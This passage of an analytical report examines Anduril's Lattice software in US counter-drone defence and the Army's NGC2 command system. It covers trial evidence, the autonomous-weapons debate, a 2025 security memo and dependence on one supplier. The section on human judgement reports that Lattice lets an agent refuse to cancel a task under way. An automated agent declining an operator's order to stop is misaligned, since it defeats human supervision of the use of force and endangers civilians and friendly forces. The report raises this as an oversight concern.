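These figures are illustrative, but they show why armed forces want to automate more of the process. Operators would have more time with longer-range sensors, or if they could approve a group of drones as targets in one step. Group approval is cheaper, but the operator may approve an attack on a friendly or civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly included in the group.

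By May 2026 the Marine Corps had fielded the system at only five installations, with non-kinetic defences, which stop a drone without physically striking it. Anvil destroyed several small drones in a demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, on March 10. The Corps plans to equip 34 installations with the full system by fiscal 2033.

### The Yuma trial and the Army's choice

The Army selected Lattice in two steps. On October 15, 2025, it named Anduril the winner of a counter-drone fire control competition it had run with the Defense Innovation Unit. The product manager, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Samiof, said the competition tested technologies "in a realistic operational environment" (Ames, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, 2025). The win clears the way for Anduril to replace FAAD C2, an older Northrop Grumman system, according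 to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril for counter-drone fire control system* (2025). In November, Anduril announced that the Army had chosen Lattice for the Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M), a programme to connect counter-drone sensors and weapons that can move with troops.

The November announcement included results from the seven-day Yuma trial, which was separate from the later Anvil demonstration. The company said Lattice connected the undisclosed sensor and effector within hours and achieved "four out of four kills" with live fire, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025).

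Four successes in four attempts is a perfect score but a very small sample. If the true success rate were only 50 percent, and each attempt were independent, a perfect score would still occur about 6 percent of the time:

0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

A system with a true success rate of 70 percent would still succeed four times in a row 24 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four straight successes rule out only rates below about 47 percent. Anduril would need 29 in a row to show that the system works at least 90 percent of the time, and that result would apply only to similar targets in similar conditions. A count of kills also doesn't measure false alarms or show whether the software would have tried to engage a friendly drone.

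The integration result is probably more useful to the Army, though it also comes from the company. Drone designs change quickly, and the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said in a statement that defences had to be "software-centric and adaptable above all else". That requires connecting unfamiliar equipment within hours. The time needed would depend on how well the maker had documented the equipment and whether it already used a common data format, so integrating one sensor and one effector doesn't establish a typical time.

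A later and broader live-fire exercise in Lithuania, Flytrap 5.0, connected more than 30 sensors and weapons in a single network running on Lattice, according to Free Press, and the Army evaluated 12 of them. This is better evidence that Lattice can connect many kinds of equipment, but it does not provide the missing error rates. Defense-Aerospace reports that officials plan counter-drone competitions at least every two years, which will give the Army more chances to compare products.

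### Human judgement in the use of force

Free Press objects that Anduril built Lattice to act faster than human judgement. Anduril describes what Lattice did in the live fire as "autonomy-enhanced fire control", which does little to address the objection because it doesn't make clear who decides to shoot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon in its 2021 position as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Someone switches it on, but its sensors and software then determine what it strikes and when, so the user may not know the specific target, time or place. The ICRC argues that this makes it hard to apply the laws of war, which require people to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in the circumstances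 of each attack. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

The ICRC wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It wants limits on other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and its use near civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

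By this standard, the Marine Corps system is relatively easy to defend because its targets are small uncrewed aircraft and an operator orders each interception. The ICRC's concern is stronger if commanders use Lattice to send weapons against vehicles or buildings with people inside, or if operators, though formally in charge, have so little time that they approve attacks with little judgement.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, answers critics by pointing out that autonomous weapons are decades old. A land mine explodes under a school bus as readily as under a tank, and Luckey argues that there is nothing morally superior about a weapon too crude to distinguish between them. This is a strong argument against land mines, and better sensors and software may well spare civilians, but that depends on how often the software is wrong, which Anduril has not disclosed for Lattice. Greater accuracy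 also doesn't settle who should be responsible for the remaining mistakes.

US policy is looser than the ICRC's proposal. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must generally review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and an operator supervises them. Drone defences could therefore become much more automatic than the Marine Corps system without needing these reviews.

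In the directive, supervision means that an operator can stop an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. Lattice lets an agent refuse to cancel a task under way. A weapon connected to Lattice would therefore need either software that accepts every order to stop while stopping is still physically possible, or a separate way for the operator to halt it.

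## Fielding Lattice across US and allied forces

NGC2, the US Army's new command system, is the broadest trial yet of Lattice outside surveillance and drone defence. A division has thousands of soldiers, often on the move, and the Army wants them all on one network.

### The four layers of NGC2

The Army divides NGC2 into four layers, which it can field separately. The transport layer carries data, such as a scout drone's report of an enemy vehicle, over satellite terminals, private 5G and other networks. The infrastructure layer is the computing hardware, including servers that process data close to the fighting. The data layer puts data into a common format and passes it to every program that needs it. The application layer contains the programs soldiers use, such as one that checks for friendly aircraft before the artillery fires.

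Lattice and Palantir's Foundry are both part of the data layer, and they have to link small computers in the field with distant data centres. The rest of the layer consists of Raft's translation tools and software from Striveworks, an AI company.

A unit can therefore receive NGC2 equipment without receiving Lattice. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas began replacing a network the Army first fielded in 2004. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an Army official as saying that the corps was getting only the transport and infrastructure layers. I Corps, which commands Army forces across the Pacific, was due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October.

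### From two prototypes to one data layer

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies were partners. Lockheed Martin led a parallel effort with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Anduril's team built its data layer from scratch, while Lockheed's team started from an existing Army network upgrade called C2 Fix, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

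Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command business, told Defense One that the team would work in short cycles: plan, develop for three weeks, take the software to the field and use soldiers' feedback in the next version, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. The first exercise, Ivy Sting 1 in September 2025, covered basic functions and commanders' updates. Howitzer crews also fired 26 live missions with the new software alongside crews using the old system. Anduril said the crews with the new software fired "in seconds" while the others struggled with delays, but this is the company's own comparison.

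By May 2026 the exercises were much larger. In Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division ran more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications at two sites in Colorado, under simulated cyber and electronic attack. That month Lockheed's team simultaneously linked sensors, weapons and airspace management from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines, according to DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service. I Corps will need a design that works over Pacific distances. Lockheed's had already done so, while Anduril's largest exercise had taken place within one state.

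The Army nevertheless chose Anduril in June to lead the common data layer. Officials had described the two efforts as complementary, and neither Breaking Defense nor DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* gives scores for comparing them. The Army made its choice a month before the Mojave Desert exercise it had planned as the prototype's final test.

Lockheed still leads the work with the 25th Infantry Division, adapting applications, algorithms and hardware to the division's needs. It now also helps install Anduril's data layer there, which Kramer said Anduril hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

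### The September 2025 security memo

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official with authority over the prototype's security approval, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. The system did not log what users did, and it hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

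Together, these weaknesses could have let an intruder with one stolen login read everything on the system without the Army having any record of it. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". The vulnerability counts are harder to interpret, because many flaws that a code scan finds cannot be exploited.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already fixed the problems. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palmer Luckey told reporters that Anduril had turned on existing Lattice features that the first prototype had not used.

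Luckey's explanation is plausible for access controls and activity logs, which the company could have switched on quickly. It does not account for the unassessed applications, because changing Lattice's settings would not make another company's code safe. Palantir's reply does not address those applications either.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said officials should have raised the matter in conversation. The public knows about these flaws only because someone wrote them down. A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but it leaves no document for an auditor to check later.

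The Army has since described a stricter process. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command assessed the system's defences alongside the exercises. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it. These measures address the memo's concerns about outside software and monitoring, and the quarantine is evidence that at least one of them works in practice. But they are not a new risk rating, and the Army's description includes less detail on whether each user can now see only the data they need.

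### The Mojave test

Project Convergence Capstone 6 ran from July 20 to 29, 2026, at Fort Irwin, California. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part. Most came from the 4th Infantry Division, which used NGC2 in a simulated battle against Fort Irwin's resident opposing force. The division kept suppliers' staff out of the training area, so soldiers had to cope with faults themselves, as they would in a war.

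As temperatures approached 43°C, servers overheated and batteries ran out and would not recharge, according to 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing equipment. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that officials are now looking for better ways to power the system.

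These hardware faults also matter for Lattice, because a unit that loses its links can keep working from its own copy of the shared picture only if the computer holding that copy is still running. Connections also failed, and some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

Many of the drones may not have been connected to NGC2. Anduril told DefenseScoop that its Bolt-M, a small attack drone, was on the network. But the soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) said either that their drones were not connected or that they did not know. The interviews covered only part of the force, and a drone can send data to a network without its pilot knowing. Still, if a pilot has to report a target by radio, NGC2 has not yet removed the delay it is meant to remove.

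The Bolt-M also had trouble with the heat. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said it overheated if it hovered too long. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the drone's cooling, software and procedures.

Army leaders called the exercise a success on the day it ended and said they would begin sending parts of NGC2 to more units. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) adds that some parts might not move forward. Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, described the system as "functional but not optimized", according to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*.

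The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which describes itself as an independent evaluator, collected soldiers' comments and matched them with data from the network. If a soldier reported a faulty application, the command's staff could check the system's logs for the cause. The command shares such findings with senior leaders after each exercise, so they may have seen more than the public has. When DefenseScoop asked in August what the exercise had shown about NGC2's abilities and limits, the command said it was still working on the results and had nothing to share. The Army therefore announced its decision to expand before it published any measurements of how fast or how reliably NGC2 moved data in the desert.

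### What the Army has agreed to buy

As with the earlier SOCOM contract, the largest figures in the Army's awards are ceilings. The main awards differ a good deal in how much spending they represent:

| Award | Headline figure | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NGC2 prototype, July 2025 | About $100 million | Development with one division |
| Enterprise agreement, March 2026 | Up to $20 billion | Maximum orders over ten years |
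| Lead for the common data layer, June 2026 | Not announced | Award under the enterprise agreement |
| Counter-drone command software, 2026 | $87 million | Contract under the enterprise agreement |
| Expansion of NGC2, September 30, 2026 | Up to $1.8 billion | $162.8 million base period for I Corps, plus options |

The U.S. Army (2026) calls the $20 billion "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The agreement sets prices and discounts in advance. The counter-drone contract counts towards the $20 billion, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

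The September contract is a firmer sign of the Army's intentions. Its base period is worth about 9 percent of the ceiling, based on figures in Ceder (2026), *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*. The Army can decide whether to take up the options as it sees how the software performs. I Corps will be a demanding first customer. It commands four divisions, and Anduril says the corps's units may be thousands of miles apart, with unreliable communications (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

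The schedule is less certain. In May 2026 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that the Army planned to equip all its divisions within five years, but should do so in two or three. The Army wants I Corps to have the system by the end of fiscal 2027, in September of that year. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said in October that this depended on resources, which were "not in my job jar". Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, puts the Army's budget request for fiscal 2027 at $904 million, while Axios puts it at $4 billion. The figures may cover different parts of the programme.

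The Army is buying applications separately. In October it gave nine companies, including General Dynamics Mission Systems, Onebrief and Rune Technologies, a total of $93.6 million for one year of work. Their programs will run on the common data layer, as Ceder (2026) explains in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. If a program works poorly, the Army can replace it without changing the underlying software.

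### A common system for drone defence

The $87 million contract came from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates drone defence across the military and other US agencies. The task force chose Lattice as a command system for this work, which gives Anduril a role well beyond the Army.

US Northern Command held Falcon Peak 26.2, a counter-drone exercise, at Yuma Proving Ground in September 2026. At least 20 companies brought sensors, interceptor drones and shotgun-based weapons, and they had to feed their sensor and targeting data into Lattice. At earlier events the customer usually brought its own copy of Lattice. This time the proving ground ran the software, according to Robert Fletcher, who leads its sensor team (Vincent, 2026, *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*).

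This arrangement makes products easier to compare, because each company has to connect to the same system and the organisers can see the results in one place. It also means a good radar may do badly if its connection to Lattice is poor. Fletcher said there would be 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept drones, which indicates the size of the exercise, not its success rate.

### Allied forces

Allied use of Lattice is harder to judge, because an ally can take part in an exercise without buying the software. Lanternfish, a 2026 demonstration, brought together undersea technology from Australia, Britain and the United States. An Ultra Maritime sonar detected uncrewed underwater vehicles and passed the tracks to Seabed Sentry, Anduril's seabed sensor system. Lattice then sent the picture to the US Navy's command system, where an operator received an alert.

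Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) is an Anduril press release. It says the sonar "consistently" detected medium and large vehicles but gives no detection rates or ranges. More usefully, it claims that neither side needed custom software to connect the sonar and the Navy's system. If so, Lattice can supply data to another command system without replacing it, which would help allies who want to keep their own. But the alerts went to American operators, so the demonstration is not evidence that Britain or Australia has adopted Lattice.

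Britain has gone further elsewhere, with the contract for the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps and the TALOS protection project. In the western Pacific, Anduril's air and missile defence system is still a US Army prototype. NextGen Defense reports that the system will automatically assign sensors to incoming threats and let commanders rehearse operations in simulation. The Army hopes it will strengthen allied defences, but the report names no allied buyer.

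Lattice is at different stages of adoption. US border agents use it every day, and the Marine Corps has installed it at a few bases. NGC2 has completed its prototype phase and is moving into I Corps, while Lanternfish was only a demonstration.

The access problem from the 2025 memo will also matter more when US forces work with allies. I Corps has to coordinate with allied forces, and an Australian officer may need to see an enemy ship's position without seeing the American intelligence source that revealed it. I Corps could not safely give that officer access to a system that showed all its data to every user.

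### Dependence on one supplier

The case for a common system rests partly on arithmetic. If 20 companies' products all had to exchange data directly, engineers might have to build a link for every pair:

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 links.

With a shared data layer, 20 products need only 20 connections, one for each. A commander could replace a poor radar with a better one without changing anything else. Fletcher described this "plug-and-play" use as the goal because it would let units buy equipment and move it between sites more freely.

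The same design makes the data layer itself hard to replace. Quinn (2026) reports in *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign* that more than 60 companies contribute to NGC2. If the Army dropped Lattice, those companies' products would need new connections unless the new supplier could reproduce the old interface. The standard licence for Anduril's developer kit would make switching harder, because it bars developers from using the kit to build for another platform. Anduril could then ask for higher prices at contract renewal, knowing how much a switch would cost the Army.

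Anduril also sells sensors, drones and interceptors, so some companies at an event such as Falcon Peak must connect to software owned by a competitor. Even without blocking a rival, Anduril would gain an advantage if its own products worked with new Lattice features a few months before the rival's did.

Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system. No company currently does in NGC2, where Palantir, Raft and Striveworks share the data layer, Lockheed has kept its role in Hawaii, and nine other companies are building applications. But controlling a single element that the others cannot work without would be enough to give Anduril a strong bargaining position.

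The Army has some protection. It can decline the options in the September contract, and it has promised that the enterprise agreement will not replace competition in future programmes. The ability to decline options will protect it less over time, because dropping Lattice after one corps has adopted it would be much cheaper than after all the Army's divisions have.

Owning the interface would give better protection. The Air Force did this with its drone fighters, and a YFQ-44A switched between two companies' software in midair. The British contract for the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps secures more limited rights, to the adapters and to export data. The US Army's March announcement describes discounts and faster purchasing but doesn't mention such rights. If the Army doesn't already have them, it will have more leverage to negotiate for them before it extends Lattice beyond I Corps.
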